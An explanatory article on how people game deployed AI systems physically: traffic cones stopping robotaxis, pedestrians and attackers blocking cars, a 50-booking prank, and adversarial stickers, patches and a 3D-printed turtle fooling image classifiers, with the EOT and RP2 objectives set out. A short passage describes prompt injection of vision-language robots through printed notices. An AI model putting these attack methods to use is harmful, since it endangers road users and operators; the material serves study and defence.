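# How people game AI systems in the physical world, and why early deployments are easy targets

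## What it means to game a deployed AI system

Gaming an AI system means deliberately behaving, or arranging the surroundings, so that the system does something its operator did not intend. In San Francisco in July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against cars, did this to driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise without access to the cars' software. They put traffic cones on the taxis' bonnets, and a reporter from the local news site Mission Local (2023) saw the taxis stop in the middle of the street.

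The cone is a simple case of a physical adversarial attack, which manipulates a system through objects, light, sound, text or behaviour that it senses, without access to its software. Computer scientists often use the term more narrowly. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes computed patterns that keep working when a camera captures them, such as printed patches or specially coloured eyeglass frames. These are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often by computed optimisation, so that a model misreads them. A cone needs no computation, and the car may well identify it correctly. The wider meaning covers both because in each case a person outside the company decides what the machine does next.

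### Error, vandalism and intrusion

Gaming an AI system requires intent, so failures that nobody provoked don't count. Driverless cars in San Francisco had such failures too. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the city's police and fire departments counted 55 occasions in six months when the cars got in the way of rescue operations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also excludes ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy. But an accidental error can become a way to game the system once a bystander notices it and learns to reproduce it.

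Vandalism would damage any machine. When a crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024), it did not rely on any quirk of the driving software. A cone, however, stops a driverless car only because of how the driving system responds; a human driver would get out and remove it. Waymo's spokesperson nevertheless told Mission Local that coning was vandalism and that the activists had misunderstood how the cars operate. A court might agree that coning is vandalism, but it would still depend on the driving system's response.

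Software intrusion means getting into the computers themselves, for instance with stolen credentials. Vassilev and colleagues assign attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, and reserve their own taxonomy for attacks that work because models learn statistical patterns from data. Gaming covers more than those attacks, because a taxi that halts for a cone may be following a hand-written rule rather than a learned pattern.

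### Four things an attacker can exploit

A deployed product contains much more than a model, and any part of it that faces the public is open to manipulation.

The most studied target is what the system perceives. In laboratory work, stickers on a road sign made an image classifier misread the sign. A presentation attack also targets perception, by showing a biometric camera something other than the live, undisguised face it is meant to check, such as a photograph of somebody else.

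An attacker can also exploit the rules a system acts on without deceiving its sensors, for example by deliberately triggering its fallback behaviour, meaning what it does when unsure. Common fallbacks include stopping and calling a person. The cone probably works this way, although neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when reporters asked why it stops their cars. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher who studied open-source driving software but not either company's own, told the US radio network NPR, in a report republished by KQED, that programmers make such vehicles as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, ordinary objects can make a car stop abruptly when the road is safe.

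Some AI systems accept instructions in ordinary language, and those instructions can come from the wrong person. In prompt injection, an outsider places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. A robot can be exposed to this if it relies on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, because the model can pick up words from the robot's surroundings. A printed notice in front of the camera can be enough. A customer who talks an AI shopkeeper into a discount exploits the same weakness just by asking.

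Finally, people can game the service around the machine, which includes booking, payment and support. A person who orders driverless taxis and never boards them ties up the fleet even though every sensor works perfectly. Academic taxonomies tend to omit this layer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks on robots and vehicles by perception, cognition, planning, action and "agentic" functions such as memory and tool use. These categories cover the machine's internal functions, so a false booking has no obvious place among them.

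### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three aims: denying other people the use of a system, such as by stopping a driverless taxi with a traffic cone; making the system produce wrong results, such as misreading a road sign; and extracting private information. They also list six capabilities, including control of the training data, the source code and the model. A person on the pavement usually has only one of the six, the ability to change the finished system's input, but can also watch how the system reacts.

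An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Much of the laboratory evidence on physical attacks is white-box, so it shows what a fully informed attacker could do, which may be far more than a stranger in the street could manage.

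A black-box attacker can partly make up for being unable to inspect the target model by designing the attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target. Attacks transfer often enough to be useful, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories, but an attacker cannot count on transfer to a particular target.

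Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate depends on whether that effect is any wrong answer from the model (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose (a targeted attack).

It also matters whether researchers measure success at the level of the model or the system. Model-level success means fooling one component on single inputs, such as one photograph of one sign. System-level success means changing what the whole product does. Li and colleagues hold that errors in perception spread into reasoning, plans and actions, which is plausible, since later stages use the output of earlier ones. But a car films a sign many times as it approaches and may carry a map with the speed limit on it, and either could correct a single misreading. We therefore can't infer the system-level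 success rate from a high model-level one. The reverse can also happen, as when the cone stops the whole car although perhaps no component has made a mistake.

### What the physical world changes

A computed pattern that fools a model as a digital file may not fool the same model through a camera. Printing alters its colours, distance shrinks it, angle skews it, and light, movement and sensor noise change it from frame to frame. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes drive-by tests in which altered road signs still fooled classifiers at high rates. It presents the tests as a reply to some researchers' early claim that adversarial examples were no concern for object detection in autonomous vehicles, because conditions around a moving car keep changing.

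The attacker also has to be there, where other people can see them. Stronger alterations generally succeed more often but are easier for a passer-by to notice, and Guo and colleagues treat this conflict as the central difficulty in designing attacks. Being seen carries legal risk too. The cone protesters wore masks and would speak to reporters only anonymously because they were unsure whether they were breaking the law.

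Other things are easier in the physical world. Pedestrians don't log in, so an operator can't lock them out after a few failed attempts. The tools may already be on the street. Safe Street Rebel collected abandoned cones, sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once, and published a video saying that "anyone can do it", as quoted by Fortune (2023). But repeated attempts take time. The black-box methods that Vassilev and colleagues review can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. A script can easily make that many, but the number would discourage someone who has to wait at the kerb for the next car.

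By that arithmetic, crude methods are the better choice, and the little evidence about real attackers suggests that they use them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing anything. The study covers one digital product, so it is only suggestive evidence about attacks on cameras and cars.

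### Laboratory origins, 2016 to 2018

Laboratory work on physical attacks, by contrast, began with heavy computation. Before 2016, research on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested what happened when the image had to pass through a camera first. They altered pictures to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier, printed the altered and unaltered versions, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. They took the photographs in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page.

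Their simplest technique, the "fast" method, finds which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. With a shift of 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the classifier correctly named 36.4% of the altered pictures after they were printed and photographed, compared with 79.8% of the printed and photographed originals. It correctly named 36.3% of the same altered pictures as digital files, so printing and photographing them barely weakened the attack.

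Subtler alterations survived printing and photographing much less often. One technique took many small steps towards whichever label the classifier considered least likely. It cut correct answers to 1.0% on digital files, but the classifier was right 60.0% of the time once the images had been printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss as a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after printing and photographing. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the subtle one. They attribute the difference to the finest adjustments depending on exact pixel values, which a printer and a camera do not preserve.

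These were white-box tests. The team also ran a small black-box demonstration, in which a phone's image-recognition app, running a different model, mislabelled several of the printouts. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, judged that the printed images seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the 2016 procedure with a newer phone and found that purely digital attacks, including the fast method, failed once printed. Attacks succeeded in that study, often reducing the classifier's accuracy to zero, when their computation took account of the classifier's output on physical images. Differences in equipment or classifier might explain the disagreement, but whether an image not computed with printing in mind still works once printed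 seems to depend on the circumstances.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that accounts for changes in how a camera sees an object. Ordinary methods search for an altered image x′ that makes the model assign a high probability to a chosen wrong label. The paper's method, Expectation Over Transformation, draws many random transformations t, which represent changes of angle, light, noise and colour. It then searches for the x′ that maximises the average of log P(wrong label | t(x′)), minus a penalty for visible change, so that the attack works across the whole range of conditions. For solid objects, the transformation includes a simulation of how a coloured surface looks from different sides.

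The team then 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and took 100 photographs while moving around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle, a target the researchers had picked at random, in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. The success rate was therefore 82% as a targeted attack and 98% as an untargeted one, where any wrong label counts. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, the rates were 59% and 90%. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

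The turtle, published at a conference in 2018, was a counterexample to the argument that a change of viewpoint would always defeat such attacks. It is weaker evidence about products in use, because the attackers had full knowledge of a single classifier and nothing acted on the label "rifle". The camera distances in their simulation also varied by only about a fifth, far less than the distance between a car and a sign varies as the car approaches. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration.

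### Early deployment

A deployed AI system, unlike a laboratory classifier, has an operator who learns from attacks, so its age may matter. Early deployment is the period when the public first encounters a kind of system and its operator has little experience of hostile use. San Francisco's robotaxis were in that period in 2023, when Waymo had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any time and the protesters objected to the city's role as a testing ground.

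A cluster of early incidents cannot show whether new systems are easier to game than established ones, or why, because a new machine attracts more pranksters and reporters than a familiar one. Better evidence would come from trying the same trick on an older and a newer version of one product. If the trick stops working, the operator has probably learned from experience, but if it still works years later, the weakness lies in something that experience does not remove, such as a car's need to stop when in doubt.

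## Robotaxis stopped by traffic cones, pedestrians and false bookings

People were stopping driverless cars on purpose before anyone put a cone on one. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026), a post on a blog about self-driving cars, reports that by December 2022 Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of autonomous cars to test them. In September 2026 a man did the same to a Tesla, and it stopped too. The two companies' cars share no software, so these incidents are not a clean test of one product over time. But the trick worked on different cars almost four years apart, so it probably depends on something they have in common, and all of them give way to people.

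### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel had long used street theatre to promote public transport. Its members took up "coning" in the weeks before 13 July 2023, when the California Public Utilities Commission planned to consider whether Waymo and Cruise could run their services around the clock in San Francisco. The commission is the state regulator that sets the hours and areas in which robotaxis may carry passengers. About a week before the planned date, the group released a video that announced a "Week of Cone" and invited the public to join in. SFist (2023), a San Francisco news site, reported that one repost on Twitter drew more than three million views in two days.

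An NPR reporter watched one of these actions. Two masked people ran into a busy street, put a cone on a driverless car and checked that nobody was inside. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. The pair left on electric bikes, expecting the car to stay there until somebody removed the cone. KQED reported that the group had done this dozens of times by then.

The protesters wanted to stop the expansion and attract attention. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the video, in which they said that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare". They also objected that nobody had asked residents for consent. One activist told the magazine Vice that the group was pushing back on "tech really taking over our cities", a remark that Futurism's *End of the Road* later repeated.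 An organiser told NPR that a common traffic cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars was a funny image that could captivate people.

Some of their complaints had official support. Jeanine Nicholson, the chief of the city's fire department, told the Washington Post that her staff had logged 66 incidents with the cars since May 2022, including cars running over fire hoses and blocking fire engines. SFist pointed out, however, that the protest caused the same problem the activists were angry about, because it made robotaxis stop and block the street.

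Neither company would confirm or deny that a cone could halt its cars. Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would report unsafe interference to the police. Cruise sent several news outlets the same statement, saying that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered more than two million meals to people short of food, and that obstructing them could cause congestion. It told Taylor that the pranks had little effect on its fleet. That is believable, because each cone held up one car until somebody removed it, and Cruise said it ran 300 cars in the city at night.

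The commission later voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours, so the protest failed in its immediate aim. Soon afterwards California's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, but that was because a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine.

The companies have not explained why a cone stops the cars, so the reason can only be inferred. Futurism states, without giving a source, that the cars perceive the cone as a traffic obstacle. This is plausible, because a driving system can normally steer around a cone on the road, but a cone on the bonnet moves with the car. Alternatively, the cone may block part of a sensor's view, or any unexpected object on the bodywork may make the system wait for a person to inspect the car. The flashing lights suggest a planned stop, which fits all three explanations. Putting a cardboard box of the same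 size on the bonnet would help to separate them. If the box also stopped the car, the cause would not be the car's ability to recognise cones.

### Passengers who cannot drive away

The cone protesters told people to choose empty cars. Others have stopped cars with passengers inside, without any equipment, because a robotaxi will not move while a person stands close to it.

In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop, a technology worker, and two other people through San Francisco, Griffith reported in The New York Times that March. The man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began to scream at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff said that they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby and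 that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. The software does not let a rider take the driver's seat and drive. After about six minutes, the man turned towards bystanders who were cheering him on and moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

Waymo's remote staff followed the same rule as the software, so calling for help did not help the passengers get away. The attacker controlled how long the stop lasted, and it ended only because he briefly lost interest.

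In a similar case in September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of its passenger, Amina Green, who filmed them until they gave up several minutes later. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on electric bikes surrounded the car of Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker, banged on its windows and told him to open up. They left after about five minutes. An empty car can get stuck in the same way. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis* (Wang, 2025) describes a night-time crowd in San Francisco's Marina District that climbed on a Waymo and blocked it. At one point three Waymos were stalled, and police had to clear a path.

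The passengers drew different conclusions about riding without a human driver. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe. He knew the car's outside cameras were recording the men, and he thought a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet to get rid of them. Green said she had felt like "a sitting duck" but still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services, where drivers had made her uncomfortable.

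In 2024 Waymo called such attacks "exceedingly rare" among the 100,000 trips a week it was then providing, according to Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her*. In 2026 its spokesperson described the attack on Fulop's car as a "rare occurrence". Neither statement included a count of attacks. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025. If, hypothetically, one trip in 100,000 had involved an attack of this kind, there would have been 150 that year. At that rate, an attack would be very unlikely for any one passenger, but the company would have to handle one every few days.

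The argument for keeping the rule is that a car that moves off with someone beside it may injure them. Waymo's own 2026 analysis of more than 170 million driverless miles found 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The figure describes the whole driving system, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from yielding to people at close range, and an attack like the one on Fulop's car wouldn't count as a crash. Caution may also cause some crashes. Griffith mentions a 2023 study that put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at double the rate for human drivers, a finding that Waymo disputed with its own data.

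SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have recognised the danger and tried to get away, even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. Such an exception would be hard to design, because the software would have to tell an attacker from someone who bangs on the window to warn of a fire, or whose coat is caught in the door. A car that wrongly stays put usually leaves its passengers frightened and late, but one that wrongly drives off may run somebody over, so staying put is the better choice as long as the doors and windows hold. Fulop disagreed with Waymo about whether they would have held. He believed that the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

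### Jumping in front of a Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Paid rides began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and within days a 25-second video of a man jumping in front of one of the cars had spread widely online. He waits behind a pole, phone in hand, and jumps into the road as the car reaches him. The car stops. He runs alongside it, returns to the pavement and tries again when it pulls away. A blue Jeep behind has to change lanes to get past. Lautier writes in *Cet homme s'amuse à se jeter devant un Cybercab* that the street is "very probably" in Austin, because Tesla carried Cybercab passengers nowhere else. Tesla did not respond to the video.

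The car stopped for all three of his attempts. Carscoops' *PSA* noted that he did not step into the road on the last one, so a feint seems to have been enough. The trick takes little effort, though one video of one man can't show how common it is.

The video shows no sign of a fault in the car, and Lautier finds it worrying that the car did exactly what it should. A human driver would have sounded the horn, opened the window and perhaps called the police, and the prankster would soon have stopped. The Cybercab just waited, and any passenger would have had to wait too. Lautier adds that nobody gets a fine when a passer-by blocks a robotaxi like this.

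### A game of chicken against a cautious car

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) examined this incentive long before Tesla launched the Cybercab. The paper used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out who gives way when a pedestrian meets a self-driving car. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, first published it online in October 2016.

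His model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A crash is the worst result for both, so each driver's best move depends on what the other is likely to do. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the motorist both want to go first. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for general readers, Millard-Ball (2016) observes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

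Some invented numbers show how much depends on that small doubt. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 2 to a pedestrian, that a collision costs 100, and that waiting is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the driver fails to yield. The average result of stepping out is then

2 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 2 − 102p.

This is above zero only if p is less than 2/102, or about 2%. If drivers fail to yield 5% of the time, stepping out has an average value of −3.1, so a sensible pedestrian waits even though 95% of drivers would yield. If they fail 1% of the time, the value is 0.98 and the pedestrian should cross. With a car that always yields, p is zero, so the value is the full 2 and waiting never makes sense.

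Millard-Ball reached the same conclusion. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes how, when he replaced the human driver in his model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian claimed the right to cross and won. He notes that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer dying to swerving. The self-driving car always loses because no company could sell one that behaved that way.

People who stop robotaxis for fun or out of anger want something other than a quicker crossing, and by the same formula they may take larger risks. If the spectacle is worth 10 to a prankster, stepping out is worthwhile as long as p is below 10/110, or about 9%. Such a person might try it even with a human driver, and with a robotaxi the risk seems to disappear. This also helps to explain the attack on Fulop's car, because a taxi driver, as Griffith remarks, would have driven away.

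Some of the model's assumptions don't always hold. One is that the car has room to stop. Someone who jumps out from behind a pole may land within the car's braking distance, and then the car can't stop in time even if its policy is to always yield. For the man in the Cybercab video, p was small but not zero.

People can also tell which cars drive themselves. Waymo's robotaxis carry spinning sensors on the roof and the Cybercab in the video was gold, so a pedestrian can treat one differently from the car behind it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caution that autonomous cars would arrive gradually, and that pedestrians unsure who was driving might keep waiting. With the invented numbers, if human drivers fail to yield 5% of the time and all cars look alike, more than about 60% of the cars would have to be autonomous before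 stepping out was worth the risk. Because today's robotaxis are recognizable, the incentive exists while they are still a small part of the traffic.

Besides pranks, Millard-Ball expected people to cross wherever they liked and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, which would slow the cars down. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be like driving along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". The incidents since then don't confirm this. They involve people who were protesting, showing off or attacking someone, and they don't show whether ordinary pedestrians step out more often in front of robotaxis.

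He also didn't think the outcome was necessarily bad. Cities could respond with fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or they could give pedestrians more of the street. Stepping out in order to make a car stop is gaming, but much of the behaviour he describes is not, because operators intend their cars to yield at crossings.

### Fifty bookings for one dead-end street

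Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer in San Francisco, found a way to tie up robotaxis with false bookings. At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people went to what he called the city's longest dead-end street and ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in, and the cars left after waiting about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. "Eventually, they disabled all rides within a 2 block vicinity until the morning," Walz wrote, as quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025).

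Walz made the prank public only on 12 October, which is why some readers thought it happened that month. SFist's *50 waymos sent to dead end sf street in pranksters ddos attack* (2025) reproduces the post with that date. The location is less certain. SFist guessed that it was near the Presidio, a park in the north-west of the city, while Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025), an article written with AI assistance, puts it on Telegraph Hill, near Coit Tower.

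A Waymo spokesperson told the magazine Road & Track, in remarks that Carscoops repeated, that the service can automatically detect a build-up of requests and limit rides to an area, and that this kept more cars from coming to the street. The spokesperson also said that many requests at once from a busy place are not unusual and that the system adapts to them. These remarks fit Walz's version, but they also mean that 50 bookings may not have brought 50 cars. Walz said that Waymo had handled the event well and compared it to the end of a big concert.

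Walz called the prank a "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send requests to a server until it can't serve its real users. The comparison fits because in both cases each request looks legitimate and the harm comes from the number of them. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, cites the prank as a sign that attackers are more likely to target the systems around a robotaxi than to take over its steering. Hong also notes that it happened despite California's requirements on vehicle cybersecurity. But Walz's group used the app as any customer would and did not break into anything.

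The prank could work without a perception error because the false information was in the booking. Waymo took the booking to mean that a person wanted a ride, and the car's cameras and lasers could not have checked whether that was true.

The low no-show fee made the prank easy. At $5 each, the whole group paid $250 to occupy enough cars to fill a street. A higher fee would discourage pranksters, but it would also punish customers who are late or can't find their car. Waymo ended the prank by switching off rides within two blocks until the morning, which also denied the service to anyone there who really wanted a ride.

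The prank did little harm. Walz recalled three or four human drivers who came across the scene, laughed and drove around the cars. A similar jam had happened without a prank in 2023, when dozens of robotaxis gathered by mistake in a residential cul-de-sac and clogged the street, KQED reported. Some people who commented on Walz's post imagined worse uses, such as jamming traffic in chosen districts on an election day. That would take many more accounts and a way past the limit that Waymo describes. It is unclear how well the limit works against people who know about it, because the July bookings all came from one spot at one moment, which is about the easiest pattern to detect.

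### What operators did in reply

Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for help in unfamiliar situations, which the company has compared to a "phone-a-friend", according to testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature. This helps when a car has trouble interpreting the road, but much less when it has correctly detected a person who refuses to move. Passengers can also reach support staff at any hour. In January 2026, the staff stayed on the line with Fulop's group throughout the attack, but company policy let them do little except offer reassurance.

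Cameras give the operator more power over people inside the car. In July 2026, Waymo's staff called the police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, after seeing two passengers who appeared to be shooting from a moving robotaxi. Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that the company disabled the car remotely and told the riders it was having trouble, which kept them inside while officers moved into position. The passengers were two 15-year-olds with a toy that fires gel beads. The police released them to their parents and passed the case to the district attorney's office.

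These passengers misused a taxi and did not trick its driving system, but the episode shows that Waymo was willing to stop a car remotely and hold it for the police. In Fulop's case, however, it would not make a car leave while a person stood next to it. The company says it looks at live cabin video only in "urgent circumstances". International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports that Waymo's use of such footage, and its calls to the police about passengers, have drawn attention from privacy advocates.

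Operators depend on the police and the courts to deal with people outside the car. Waymo has sued people who vandalised its vehicles. In August 2025 the SF District Attorney (2025) announced four vandalism charges against Walker Reed Quinn, who allegedly dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo. He was already on release in other cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police arrested a man for tearing parts off a Waymo at a busy junction.

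All of these cases involve damage, which is easier to prosecute than standing in the road. After the crowd in the Marina District blocked a Waymo without visibly damaging it, the San Francisco police did not confirm any arrests or citations. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on transport, told Wang that the police should treat such cases very strictly, at least at first, to send a message. In the crossing game, if the car always yields, a 1-in-20 chance of a fine worth 40 lowers the pedestrian's average payoff by 2, which cancels the gain from stepping out. Enforcement could therefore restore the deterrent that a careful car removes, without making the car more dangerous. But officers would have to catch one offender in twenty, and they could not reach Fulop within six minutes.

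Waymo's software has also become a bit more aggressive and human-like since the cars first appeared in San Francisco, according to SFist, though it is still very cautious near crossings when pedestrians are about. A more assertive car may be harder to delay by hovering at the kerb. The change did not help Fulop, because the rule about people close to the car still applied.

### Whether cones still work

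Neither Waymo nor the press has published a test of whether a cone on the bonnet still immobilises a Waymo. Futurism's 2025 article describes the effect in the present tense, but is referring to the protests of 2023. Hoodline lists cones on sensors among Quinn's alleged acts in 2025 but doesn't say whether they stopped the car. Waymo has not announced a fix, and announcing one would mean admitting that the trick had worked. A cone probably still stops the car, since the car still can't remove it, but this is a guess.

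Robotaxis have also driven past cones standing on the road. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 robotaxis because its cars had entered closed roadworks on freeways 13 times. On 18 May, seven cars had driven between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The system had either failed to recognise the closure or given priority to avoiding other obstacles. ynet's *איבדו שליטה* ("They Lost Control") reports that three more cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 on 5 November. California then barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways until it could show that it had corrected the problem, and the company suspended freeway trips across the country. Nobody was gaming the cars in these cases, but they show that a Waymo does not stop for every cone. That makes it more likely that the 2023 trick depended on the cone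 being on the bonnet, where it left no gap for the car to drive through as cones on a road do.

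## Altered traffic signs, in the laboratory and on cars for sale

Attacks on traffic signs target a car's perception, whereas a cone on the bonnet may leave it intact. They change how a sign looks to a camera, so the software misreads or misses it while people still see an ordinary sign with some stickers or graffiti.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They chose road signs partly because someone who can't get into a car's software can still reach the signs the car depends on. A sign's plain design makes a computed pattern hard to hide, so the team shaped the pattern like graffiti, which people expect on street signs and ignore.

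Like the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, the team's Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, computes one pattern for many views at once. It searches for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + average over views i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ).

The last term makes the attack work. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a particular distance and angle, in particular light, and Tᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to match that picture. The classifier is f, the attacker's target label is y*, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from y*. Because the method averages J over all the pictures, a pattern that works in only one view scores badly.

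The other two terms keep the pattern small and printable. M is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else, so the search can't alter the background or the rest of the sign. ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the visible change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts against the pattern. NPS, the "non-printability score", rises when the pattern contains colours a printer can't reproduce.

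The turtle's makers had used only simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs in different conditions, because they thought a simulation might miss some physical effects.

The team tested the stickers on two classifiers it had built. One distinguished 17 common American signs and was right on 91% of its test images. The other used a set of German signs and was right on 95.7%. The team replaced the German stop signs in that set with American ones because it had no German stop signs to put stickers on.

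In the first test, the researchers photographed the sign with a stationary camera from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The American classifier's top label was 45 mph every time, so the "100%" in the paper's abstract is based on 15 viewing positions. In one of the close views, the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for the wrong label and 0.31 for "stop". A different design, with stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE", succeeded from 10 of the 15 positions, and a pattern computed for the German classifier succeeded from 12.

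For the second test, they fixed a phone to a car, filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and tested every tenth frame of the video. The American classifier labelled 84.8% of these frames as a 45 mph limit, and the German one labelled 87.5% as its own target, a limit of 80. The phone moved as a car's own camera would, but neither classifier controlled the car.

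The researchers tested white-box attacks but not black-box ones. They also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used a partly random crop instead, the American classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 70% of images and the German one did so for 60%. Counting all wrong labels, the error rates were still 90% and 100%.

The cropping matters because nobody crops images for a car. A car needs an object detector, a model that finds and names the signs in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a reply from October 2017, states its conclusion in its title. The sticker team had shared its data with the critics. Two years later, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* still concluded that such signs posed no danger to detectors for the time being, though it added that detectors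 had weaknesses of their own. By then the sticker team had adapted RP2 to attack a detector, in work published in 2018. Researchers eventually tried this version on cars for sale.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Most new cars in the United States now come from brands that offer traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance feature that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and usually displays them on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security symposium in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of the feature at 13 of the 15 best-selling brands and tested whether published attacks could defeat it. Only two earlier papers on patches and posters had tested attacks on a commercial car, and each used a single car model and tried each attack once.

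The study concentrated on hiding attacks, which make a recognition system miss a sign that is still in place. The stickers in 2017 had a different effect, making the system mistake one sign for another. The team chose the three published hiding methods that had already worked, in physical tests, on models other than the one used to design them: the detector version of RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022).

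None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. On the models the patterns were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. FTE came within a tenth of a percentage point of its original result, and SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in its original paper. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

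The team computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are common object detectors with different designs.

The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, the paper calls the tested cars C1 to C4 and doesn't reveal which of the five is missing. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both. With these five functions to attack, three attacks and two surrogate models, there were 30 combinations.

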